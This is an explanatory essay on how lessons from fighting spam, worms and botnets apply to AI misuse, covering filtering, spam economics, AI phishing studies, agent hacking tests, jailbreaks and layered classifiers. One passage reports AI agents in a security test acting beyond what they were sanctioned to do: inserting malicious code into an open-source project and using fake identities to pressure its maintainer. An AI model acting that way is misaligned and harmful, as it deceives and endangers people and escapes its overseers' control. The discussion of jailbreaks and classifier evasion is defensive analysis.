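# What internet security's response to spam, worms and botnets teaches about defending against AI misuse

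## What were spam, worms and botnets, and what is AI misuse?

Spam, worms and botnets are forms of automated abuse that spread as the internet grew from the late 1980s on. Spam is unwanted messages sent in bulk, usually to sell or to defraud. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Each let a few people do harm on a scale that would once have taken a large organisation, and engineers, companies and governments spent some three decades learning to contain them. AI misuse, the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to do harm, poses a related problem because it also makes wrongdoing that once took labour or skill easy to repeat.

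### How they fed one another

Spam came first, in 1978, when Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, advertised a new system to about 400 users of ARPANET, the precursor of the internet. The frauds that spam later carried are older. In the late 1800s, swindlers sent letters promising a share of a Spanish prisoner's fortune in return for an advance fee. Email made such frauds cheaper to run. A swindler has to buy a stamp for every letter, but sending another email costs almost nothing, so a campaign can be profitable even if hardly anyone answers.

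A mail provider that noticed a flood of junk from one address could block that address. Worms offered spammers a way around this by infecting other computers, which could then send the spam. A typical worm tried internet addresses one after another, often at random, until it reached a machine with a particular software flaw. It used the flaw to install a copy of itself, and the copy began searching in turn, so the number of infected machines could keep doubling until few vulnerable ones remained. Some worms only spread, but others also installed a bot, a small program that contacted its operator for instructions. Thousands of machines with the same bot made a botnet.

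The operator could then rent the botnet to spammers, who sent their mail through computers in thousands of ordinary homes and offices. The operator could also make every machine request pages from one website at the same moment, so that real visitors could not get through (a denial-of-service attack). Spam in turn carried infected attachments and links that brought new machines into the botnet. Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, went through most of this cycle. It gathered millions of Windows computers into a botnet, and in April 2009 one version installed a second program, Waledac, which sent spam. Many criminals built botnets without a worm, using only infected attachments.

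### Timeline, 1988 to 2026

- November 1988: The Morris worm disables thousands of machines on the young internet, and the US Defense Department funds the first computer emergency response team.
- April 1994: Two American lawyers advertise their immigration services to some 6,000 online discussion groups, and the word "spam" catches on.
- September 1999: MITRE, an American non-profit, launches CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws.
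- January 2003: The Slammer worm spreads around the world in minutes.
- October 2003: Microsoft starts to issue its security fixes on a fixed day each month.
- December 2003: The United States adopts its first federal law on spam.
- November 2008: Internet providers disconnect McColo, a Californian hosting company on which several botnets depended, and spam drops sharply for a time.
- October 2016: The Mirai botnet, made of hijacked cameras and routers, knocks well-known websites offline.
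- May 2017: The WannaCry worm locks the files of hospitals and companies and demands a ransom.
- November 2021: CISA, the US cyber agency, opens its KEV catalogue, a list of flaws known to have served in real attacks.
- November 2025: The AI company Anthropic reports that an attacker used its models to automate most of an intrusion.
- April 2026: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview becomes the first AI model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network set by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.
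- August 2026: The same institute discloses that AI agents in its tests had acted against a real software project.
- November 2026: Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.
- December 2026: The AI Security Institute announces that two OpenAI models have solved its hardest simulated network.

### The life of a flaw

One invented example can illustrate most of the vocabulary of computer security. Suppose that 10,000 dental practices run the same booking program on their own servers. The program has a page for uploading X-ray images, but its developers forgot to make it check the type of file being uploaded. Anyone can upload a small program instead of an image and make the server run it. That mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, because it lets someone do what they should not be able to do.

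A researcher notices the vulnerability on 1 March. She writes a short script that sends such a file and takes control of a test server. The script is an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of a vulnerability. She tells the software company privately, and its programmers start working on a fix. But a criminal gang has also found the vulnerability, and on 20 March it breaks into six practices. The vulnerability is now a zero-day, meaning that attackers are using it before a fix is publicly available.

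On 2 April the company releases a patch, a change to the software that makes the server reject anything other than an image. It also registers the flaw in CVE. Security teams, scanning tools and news reports can all use the entry's number to identify the flaw. Researchers measure the time to exploit from the disclosure or patch to the first known attack. Here it is minus thirteen days, because the first known attack came before the patch.

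The patch protects only the practices that install it, and it also helps other attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the company changed and work back to the mistake. In the first week 6,000 practices install the patch, and 3,000 more do so by June. Another 990 follow over the next year. The last ten servers sit forgotten in cupboards. The final one stays open to an attack that anyone could copy until it gets the patch in November of the following year, nineteen months after the fix came out.

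### Four defences

The internet's defenders developed four practices against this kind of abuse. Mail providers use filtering to hold back incoming messages that look like spam. People who find a software flaw follow coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maker privately and publishing the details after a fix or an agreed deadline. In routine patching, makers release fixes on a regular schedule, and users install them or have their machines do so automatically. Organised incident response relies on standing teams that collect reports of attacks, warn others who may be at risk and coordinate the repair.

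### AI misuse, and two ways to defend against it

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists scams, blackmail, covert influence campaigns, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons among the malicious uses of AI. It puts malfunctions, in which a system causes harm by failing, in a separate category.

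Some events of 2026 looked like hacking but were malfunctions. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes the institute's own case, in which agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving it. The testers had not sanctioned any of this, so it was not misuse, but it is relevant to what someone who wanted such an attack could get an agent to do.

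"AI misuse defence" can mean two different jobs. One is to protect computers and people from attackers who use AI. This falls to those who run networks, write software and deliver email, and it matters little to them which model the attacker has. The other is to stop AI models from being used for harm, which falls mainly to the companies that build and host them. These companies train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (programs that flag suspicious patterns in requests, such as attempts to obtain malicious code), and close the accounts of known attackers. Bengio and colleagues discuss both jobs under the heading of mitigations, which is one way the two get confused.

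OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve.

Such safeguards also work only while the company controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it offline, where no provider sees the requests. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If it stays near that size, safeguards on the leading closed models give defenders roughly half a year before the same ability is available without safeguards. Safeguards can also get in the way of protecting networks, since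 a model that refuses all questions about hacking is less useful to the people who fix flaws.

### What AI agents can do in hacking today

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or command line. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition: agents act independently, use tools and interact with varied environments to achieve goals. In an attack, the operator sets the goal, such as copying a company's customer database. The model issues a command, for example a network scan, reads the result and chooses the next command, continuing until it reaches the goal or the budget runs out. A human intruder works in much the same way, but the operator of an agent can start a hundred copies of it at once.

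As recently as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues described AI agents as strong at single steps and weak at long sequences. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system had found 77% of the flaws the organisers planted in real software. In the intrusion of November 2025, the attacker's models had done 80–90% of the work, and people had stepped in at the critical decisions. But agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI had carried out from start to finish.

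That picture of weak stamina is out of date. The AI Security Institute's 1 December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes a simulated corporate network with stronger security controls than the one Claude Mythos Preview beat in April, and with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models beat it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that the UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a solution until the following year. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

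Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The lack of a security team may matter most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short individual tasks. Astra's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. In evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. An agent that can get through a network but is only middling at hiding would presumably do worse against defenders who are watching. The institute regards its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models conducted original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

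It is less clear how far this ability extends to the best-protected systems. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach that threshold, and it found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This may be partly because the two companies define "hardened" differently.

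The AI Security Institute tracks the pace of AI progress in hacking with a "time horizon", the length of hacking task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete at a given rate of reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for 80% reliability was 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from just under threefold to nearly sixfold.

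Attackers have begun to use the capabilities that the tests measure. On 3 November 2026, British officials said that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining freely available hacking frameworks, built for testing defences, with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploit is new. In the centre's view, established security practice still works, but organisations that neglect the basics have less room for error.

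### The test for each defence

If agents mostly exploit familiar weaknesses, the familiar defences deserve a close look. Their past success does not show that they will work against agents, because each depended on conditions that its builders could take for granted. The patch in the invented example protected only the dental practices that installed it before an attacker arrived, so its value depended on how fast each side moved. Filtering, coordinated disclosure and incident response had their own conditions, some technical and some a matter of money or trust. The test for each of these four defences is whether the conditions that made it work still hold against an attacker with capable agents.

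## How was spam brought under control, and does the method work against AI-written messages?

Mail providers contained spam by combining several imperfect checks, each on a different property of a message, such as the machine that sent it, the words in it or the sender's past conduct. A spammer has to get past all of them. AI greatly changes some of these properties and barely affects others, so how well filtering works against AI-written messages depends on which checks were blocking most of the spam.

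### Blocklists

When one mail server connects to another, the receiving server gets the connecting server's numerical internet address before it receives any mail. It can look the address up in a blocklist, a shared list of addresses that have recently sent spam, and refuse the connection if the address is listed. Blocklist operators find some of these addresses through spam traps, which are mailboxes that belong to nobody and so should get no mail.

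Botnets gave spammers a way round such lists, and *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how well it worked. In spring 2008 the team monitored the Storm botnet and a blocklist of 4 to 6 million addresses. Of 40,864 hijacked machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list. Most of those were listed before the team saw them receive orders to send spam, and the rest were typically added within about an hour and a half of those orders. Such fast listing would have ruined a spammer with a few rented servers, but Storm's operators could tolerate it because newly infected machines kept joining the botnet.

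### The Bayesian filter

A blocklist doesn't stop the first spam messages from a machine with no history of sending them, so providers also look at content. Early content filters used hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending six months writing them. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, but the last few per cent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail.

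His alternative was a program that counts words. It starts with two piles of mail, about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and gives each word a probability *p* that a message containing it is spam:

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*H*)

Here *b* is the number of times the word occurs in the spam pile, and *B* is the number of messages in that pile; *g* and *H* are the same counts for legitimate mail. The factor of 2 makes the filter less likely to block a message, because losing a legitimate message harms a user far more than receiving an extra advertisement. Suppose each pile holds 4,000 messages, and a word occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail. Then *b*/*B* is 0.05, 2*g*/*H* is 0.005, and *p* is 0.05/0.055, or about 0.91. Graham kept every *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, and assigned 0.4 to words new to the program.

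When a message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose *p* lies furthest from 0.5 and combines them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

*P* = (*p*₁ × … × *p*₁₅) / (*p*₁ × … × *p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*₁₅))

The formula treats the words as independent, which they are not, but it works well enough in practice. A message with *P* above 0.9 counts as spam.

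One of Graham's examples is easiest to follow as odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), because odds multiply. Three words in the message, "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each have a *p* of 0.99, which is odds of 99 to 1 each and about 970,000 to 1 together. Four more, including "investment" and "valuable", raise the odds by a factor of about 2,300. But eight words, including "shortest", "mandatory" and "sorry", were much more common in his legitimate mail, and together they cut the odds by a factor of 237 million. That leaves odds of 9.3 to 1, or a *P* of 0.9027, so the filter only just catches the message.

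Few messages came so close to the cutoff, and in a more typical spam all fifteen words had a *p* of 0.99. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages. It also kept up with evasion, because when spammers misspelt a suspicious word to hide it, the misspelling soon became a stronger sign of spam than the original. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham later counted words separately by where they appeared, and "free" scored 98% in a subject line but only 65% in the body.

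Graham also reasoned that to beat his filter, a spammer would have to write mail that looked just like the recipient's ordinary correspondence and make the technical headers look innocent too. He thought such a message could contain little more than a friendly line and a link.

### Who sent it, and what recipients thought of it

Email's original design let any server put any name in the "From" line, and three standards largely fixed this. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sending server against that list. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sending server add a cryptographic signature that lets the receiver confirm which domain signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) lets the owner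 of the domain in the "From" line tell receivers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that passes neither check for that domain.

A valid signature does not prove that a sender is honest, since a swindler can register a domain one letter away from a bank's and sign every message correctly. The standards matter because they let providers tie a sender's reputation to a stable identity. Providers record how much mail each domain and address sends, how much of it goes to nonexistent mailboxes, and how often recipients report it as spam or rescue it from the junk folder. A new domain has no record, so a provider will accept only a little of its mail at first, and a spammer who ruins one domain's reputation has to start again with another.

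Large providers have an advantage here. If a campaign goes to a million mailboxes at one provider, the first few hundred complaints can protect everybody who has not yet opened their mail. The administrator of a small company's server may see three copies and no complaints. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) also points to these gains from scale, and estimates that users would receive 100 times as much spam without any filtering. In the Storm experiment, Gmail let 0.00683% of one campaign's test messages into the inbox, Yahoo 0.00173% and Hotmail none. A commercial filtering appliance at the researchers' own department let in 0.131%, about nineteen times Gmail's share. Kanich and colleagues warned against ranking the products on one campaign, and their appliance ran on a slightly permissive setting, but the gap is in the expected direction.

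Size also has a drawback, because spammers can test their messages against a filter that is the same for everyone. Brunton (2013), in *Spam*, describes how Storm's operators tried new campaigns on Hotmail and Yahoo accounts before releasing them. Graham had wanted each user to have their own word probabilities for this reason. Still, the big providers seem to have gained more from learning quickly than they lost because spammers could easily study their filters.

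In February 2024 Google and Yahoo also used their size to make bulk senders follow good practice if they wanted their mail delivered. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Yahoo set similar terms without specifying a volume, and Microsoft followed for Outlook.com in May 2025. Google has said that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages, in 2024. The rules still let a sender choose the weakest DMARC policy, which requests no action from receivers. But bulk mail without a verifiable sender, which used to be ordinary, now has trouble reaching the largest mail services in the West.

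### Why spam paid, and what it cost everyone else

Filters could reduce spam without stopping every message, because spam is a business and shrinks when a campaign costs more than it earns. The best measurement of that balance comes from Kanich and colleagues, who infiltrated the Storm botnet by running eight of the relay machines that passed orders to its spam-sending computers. They rewrote the links in some of those orders so that anyone who clicked would land on a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy.

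Over 26 days the botnet tried to send 347.6 million of these altered pharmacy messages, and mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million. The copied shop received 10,522 visits from real people, 28 of whom tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million attempted messages. By the researchers' figures, about 2 in 100 recipients respond to advertising sent by post. The shop showed an error page at the checkout, so nobody knows how many of the 28 would have paid, though accounts of the study usually call them sales.

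The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88. The team estimated that it had seen 1.5% of Storm's network, so the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500 on the days when it was active. At the higher rate, a year of continuous sending would bring in about $3.5 million. But spam services charged a little under $80 per million messages, so a customer would have paid more than $25,000 to send this campaign and earned back about a tenth of that, before the shop took its share. Storm probably kept running because its owners sent their own spam and paid no one for delivery. This is a single campaign from 2008, but it suggests that spammers' margins were thin enough for a new defence to hurt them.

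Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is a loss of about $100 for every dollar collected, and it would have been larger if firms had not spent money on filters. Spammers bear none of this loss and can respond to better filters by sending more mail, which Kanich and colleagues say happened.

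### Cutting off the money

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a choke point elsewhere in the spam business. They collected nearly a billion spam-advertised links between August and October 2010, identified the sales organisation behind each shop, and placed more than 100 orders. One order began with a Viagra advertisement sent by the Grum botnet. The link led to a site with a domain from a Russian registrar, a web server in Brazil and a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from Chennai ten days later.

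Most links in such a chain are easy to replace. A domain cost under a dollar in bulk, and criminals sold access to hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand. A bank that will knowingly handle payments for such a shop is much harder to find. In the study, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, replica watches and software. A shop needs a merchant account to accept cards, and opening one at another bank could take days or weeks.

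Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing those banks to spammers would not end spam, because much of it sells no goods. The idea could soon be tested, as Visa tightened its rules on pharmacies and counterfeit goods in 2011 and brand owners began making undercover purchases. Each purchase revealed which merchant account received the money. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank.

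McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales organisations through this campaign. Accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint in all but a handful of cases. The researchers then placed another order with each seller to see what it did next. Of the accounts that closed without a complaint, 36% were replaced by another account at the same bank. After a complaint, only about 10% were, and 69% of the sellers moved to a new bank. A forced move was expensive because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue for months, and a seller who left in bad standing could forfeit more than $1 million.

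Yet only 21% of the sellers could no longer take an order after a complaint, hardly more than the 18% among the rest. Complaints mostly disrupted the sellers' business without ending it. Counterfeit software was an exception, because one large manufacturer pursued all the sellers and every new account they opened. "The sun is setting on the OEM era", wrote a participant on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, another message announced that all the programmes had closed. The pharmacies faced less systematic pressure and survived. Fourteen of them began telephoning customers before charging their cards, to weed out undercover buyers. McCoy (2016) reports that rogue payment processors were by then sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

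These figures help explain why spam was contained but not ended. Filtering kept most of it away from readers but left the cost of sending near zero, so a campaign could survive on one buyer per twelve million messages. Measures that raised senders' costs worked only while someone kept them up. The 2008 shutdown of the hosting company McColo, for example, cut spam volume sharply for a time. Pressure on card payments hurt spammers who sold products, but it doesn't stop a fraudster who persuades victims to send money directly, because that fraudster doesn't need a merchant account.

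### Which signals AI weakens

AI-written messages weaken wording more than any other signal. Replacing "madam" with a neutral word in Graham's borderline message cuts the odds of spam by a factor of 99 and lowers *P* from 0.90 to 0.09. A language model asked for a courteous business letter in modern English would probably make that change unprompted. It could also add words that make mail look personal. Graham noticed that "Lisp", a programming language he often wrote about, worked as a kind of password to his inbox, because his friends used it and spammers did not. An AI agent that looked him up would find the word within seconds.

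Repeated wording was already a poor sign of spam before AI. The Storm botnet built each message from a template and lists of interchangeable parts, so no two were quite alike, but the pitch stayed the same. A language model can also change the pitch, writing to one person about a late invoice and to another about a school trip.

AI does much less to improve a sender's reputation. Filters can still block a well-written message if it comes from a blocklisted machine, and better wording can't produce a valid signature for a bank's domain. An agent can register new domains and gradually build up a history for them, but it has to pay for each one and start again when complaints arrive. It might also try to corrupt the complaint data, for instance by running thousands of accounts that move its own spam out of the junk folder. Spammers have tried to corrupt filtering data before. Levchenko and colleagues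 found that the Rustock botnet advertised millions of worthless domains to fill blocklists with useless entries.

These surviving signals work best against bulk mail. A fraudster who writes to forty people a day stays far below any bulk-sender threshold and may never draw enough complaints to get a bad reputation. If he writes from the stolen account of a victim's colleague, the address, the signature and the reputation are all genuine. The hours it took to study each target used to limit this kind of careful fraud, but an AI agent saves the fraudster that time.

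### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, money or access. By 2024 researchers had good evidence that AI could match people at it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups and counted who clicked the link. Ordinary phishing emails drew clicks from 12% of recipients, and emails that human experts had tailored to each person drew clicks from 54%. A language-model system that searched the web for each target and wrote the email by itself also reached 54%, and adding a human editor raised that only to 56%. The groups were small and the participants had agreed to be in a study, so the similarity between the AI and human results is more informative than the click rates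 themselves.

Work from 2025 suggests that AI then overtook human specialists at phishing. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has repeatedly compared an AI agent with its own specialists in simulated attacks on its customers' employees. The agent was 31% less effective than the specialists in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024, and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt has an interest in alarming results, and the absolute difference was small, with 2.78% of employees falling for the agent's messages and 2.25% for the specialists'. In September 2025 Reuters reporters worked with Heiding to test a more exposed group. They had popular chatbots write phishing emails and sent a selection to 108 older volunteers in California, about 11% of whom clicked. All these models are more than a year old, and a click does not necessarily lead to a loss.

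Criminals have taken up the tools too. The email security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University examined spam from February 2022 to April 2025. To train their detectors, they assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The low figure is surprising because the most targeted fraud would seem to benefit most from AI. One possible reason is that these messages are short and easy for a person to write.

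Barracuda's sample contained only mail that its own systems had caught, so it can't be used to measure how much AI-written spam got through, but it shows that AI authorship alone does not defeat a filter. Filters can use language models too. In the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of the phishing emails in a test set without flagging a legitimate one. A provider that handles billions of messages a day would need much stronger evidence on false positives than a small test set can give, since one error in 10,000 would still misfile hundreds of thousands of messages a day.

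The immediate harm is to human readers. For twenty years companies taught their staff to look for clumsy grammar and odd greetings, but the absence of these signs no longer suggests that a message is safe. Safeguards on AI models might stop some of these messages from being written, but they are a separate defence with their own weaknesses.

### Why scammers wrote badly on purpose

Bad writing may also have helped the scammers. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that scammers use the notorious story of a Nigerian fortune because it puts sensible people off replying. The first email is almost free to send, but every reply begins a correspondence that takes hours of somebody's time, and most people who reply will lose interest or grow suspicious before they pay. For the scammer, these people are false positives, and an absurd opening drives them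 off early.

Herley puts this in terms of a population in which a fraction *d* of people are viable, meaning that an attack on them will succeed. A success yields a net gain *G*, and a failed attempt costs *C*. Attacking everyone brings in *dG* and loses (1 − *d*)*C* per person, so it pays only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If one person in 100 is viable, a scammer can target everyone without losing money only if a success is worth at least 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise he has to select his targets, and his mistakes become expensive. In Herley's model, making victims ten times rarer can reduce the number he finds a thousandfold, because he must pursue only near-certain victims and leave most viable people alone. If failures cost nothing, he can profit from targeting everyone, provided there are any victims at all. Bulk advertising spam comes close to that case, which is why spammers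 don't select recipients.

Herley supports this elegant argument with a model but no data on what real scammers earned. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that there are no data on success rates, and that new scammers may be copying a cheap format. Both explanations could be true, because scammers could have copied one another without understanding why the format paid.

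An agent that handles the replies lowers *C*. Suppose that a successful fraud brings in $2,000 and that a failed correspondence costs $20 in wages. The scammer then needs about one viable person among every 100 who reply, so an absurd opening is useful because it scares sceptics away. If an agent can conduct the same correspondence for 20 cents, one in 10,000 is enough. The scammer can now afford to answer sceptics, and the best opening is the most believable one he can get. Flooding scammers with hopeless replies, a defence that follows from Herley's argument, also becomes less effective, because the scammer loses very little when a program, rather than a person, spends hours answering them.

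Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested this step directly. They studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends a stranger over weeks before proposing a fraudulent investment. They interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations and concluded that 87% of the labour was scripted conversation of the kind AI can take over. They then had an AI agent and human operators chat with volunteers for a week, without telling the volunteers which was which. The volunteers trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request at the end, against 18% for the human operators. The study was small and the request was harmless, but the result undercuts the assumption that long conversations need a person. That assumption accounted for most of *C*.

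Most of what remains of *C* is the cost of collecting the money. Herley observes that thieves have stolen millions of banking passwords, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", people who receive stolen funds and pass them on. Cryptocurrency has made collecting the money easier, but many victims still begin with an ordinary bank transfer. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of fraud who are tricked into making such a transfer, up to £85,000 per case, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. That gives the bank that holds the mule's account a reason to close it, much as the threat of card-network fines gave the pill sellers' banks a reason to close their accounts in 2011.

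## Can AI companies filter misuse of their models as mail providers filter spam?

AI companies can catch much of the misuse that passes through their own services, using layered checks like a mail provider's. The biggest difference is that an attacker can choose his AI supplier, whereas a spammer can't choose the recipient's mail provider and has to get past Gmail's filter to reach a Gmail user. An attacker blocked by one company's checks can try another company, or download an open-weight model and run it with no checks.

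### From refusals to bans

The first check is the model itself, which developers train to decline clearly harmful requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives stealing login credentials as an example. Training alone is a weak barrier against a determined user. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one of Anthropic's models refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons when it had no further protection.

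Classifiers add that protection. One reads the request before the main model answers, and another reads the answer as it is written and can stop it partway. Graham trained his spam filter on real spam and real legitimate mail, but an AI company has few real attacks to learn from. Sharma and colleagues therefore listed permitted topics, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals, and had a language model generate example conversations for both. To cover a new danger, the company adds it to the list and generates more examples.

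Serious misuse usually takes many requests, so companies also review accounts over time. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes monitoring that runs after the conversation and compares activity with intelligence about known attackers and hijacked accounts. The company can then reduce an account's quota, make the user log in again or remove access. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic gives the accounts it investigates a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Multiplying them would give zero for someone who had built working malware but had no known victim, and Anthropic wants to notice that person early.

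AI companies can use identity checks to loosen the filter for people with a good reason to get past it. Security professionals can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for help that the companies withhold from the public.

Like a large mail provider, a large AI company sees many attackers and can use what it learns from one against the next. A ban also makes another attempt harder, since the attacker needs a new account and perhaps a new phone number and payment card. Anthropic charges for some refused requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Someone who tries thousands of wordings may therefore pay for failed attempts, which spammers rarely did. But the charge applies only to requests refused by the classifiers with the lowest false-positive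 rates, which do not include the one for hacking.

AI companies have no good equivalent of the "report spam" button. The victim of an intrusion is usually not the AI company's customer and can't tell which model the attacker used. Outside investigators sometimes help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that the company found after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. On the other hand, an AI company may see an influence campaign while its operators are still planning it, before a social media site has anything to remove.

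### Ten thousand false alarms

Serious misuse is far rarer than spam, which makes false positives a much bigger problem. Suppose an AI company handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It finds 99 attacks but flags about 10,000 innocent sessions, so only about one flag in 100 is right. If half of 10 million emails were spam, a filter with the same error rates would catch 4.95 million spam messages and misfile 5,000 legitimate ones, so about 99.9% of its flags would be right.

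A company that banned every flagged user would therefore ban about 100 innocent people for each attacker. It can do better by checking the flagged sessions again. Suppose a slower classifier or a human analyst confirms 95% of the real attacks and clears 99% of the false alarms. That would leave 94 attacks and about 100 false alarms, few enough for a team to investigate properly.

Checking requests in two stages works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system with that property. Its first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes almost no extra computing power. The probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores. The errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those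 of two separate classifiers. The probe can flag exchanges on weak evidence because a flag leads to a closer check rather than a refusal. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of requests, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

Account history also helps separate attackers from innocent users. Suppose every account in the example has 20 sessions, and the 100 malicious sessions come from five accounts. Almost every session on those five accounts raises a flag. If false alarms fall at random, an innocent account has about a one in a million chance of collecting three or more, so on average fewer than one of the 500,000 innocent accounts would reach three. Investigating every account with at least three flags would therefore find all five attackers and almost no innocent users.

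In practice, though, false alarms repeatedly hit the same people, such as network security testers, whose honest work looks suspicious. An attacker can also spread 100 sessions over 100 accounts so that no account builds up a history.

### How well classifiers resist attack

Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised the refusal rate on the jailbreak prompts from 14% to over 95%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. A patient attacker could still exploit a 5% failure rate. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. If the company closed the account after three refused attempts, the chance per account would fall to about 14%, so classifiers and bans are much more effective together than either is alone.

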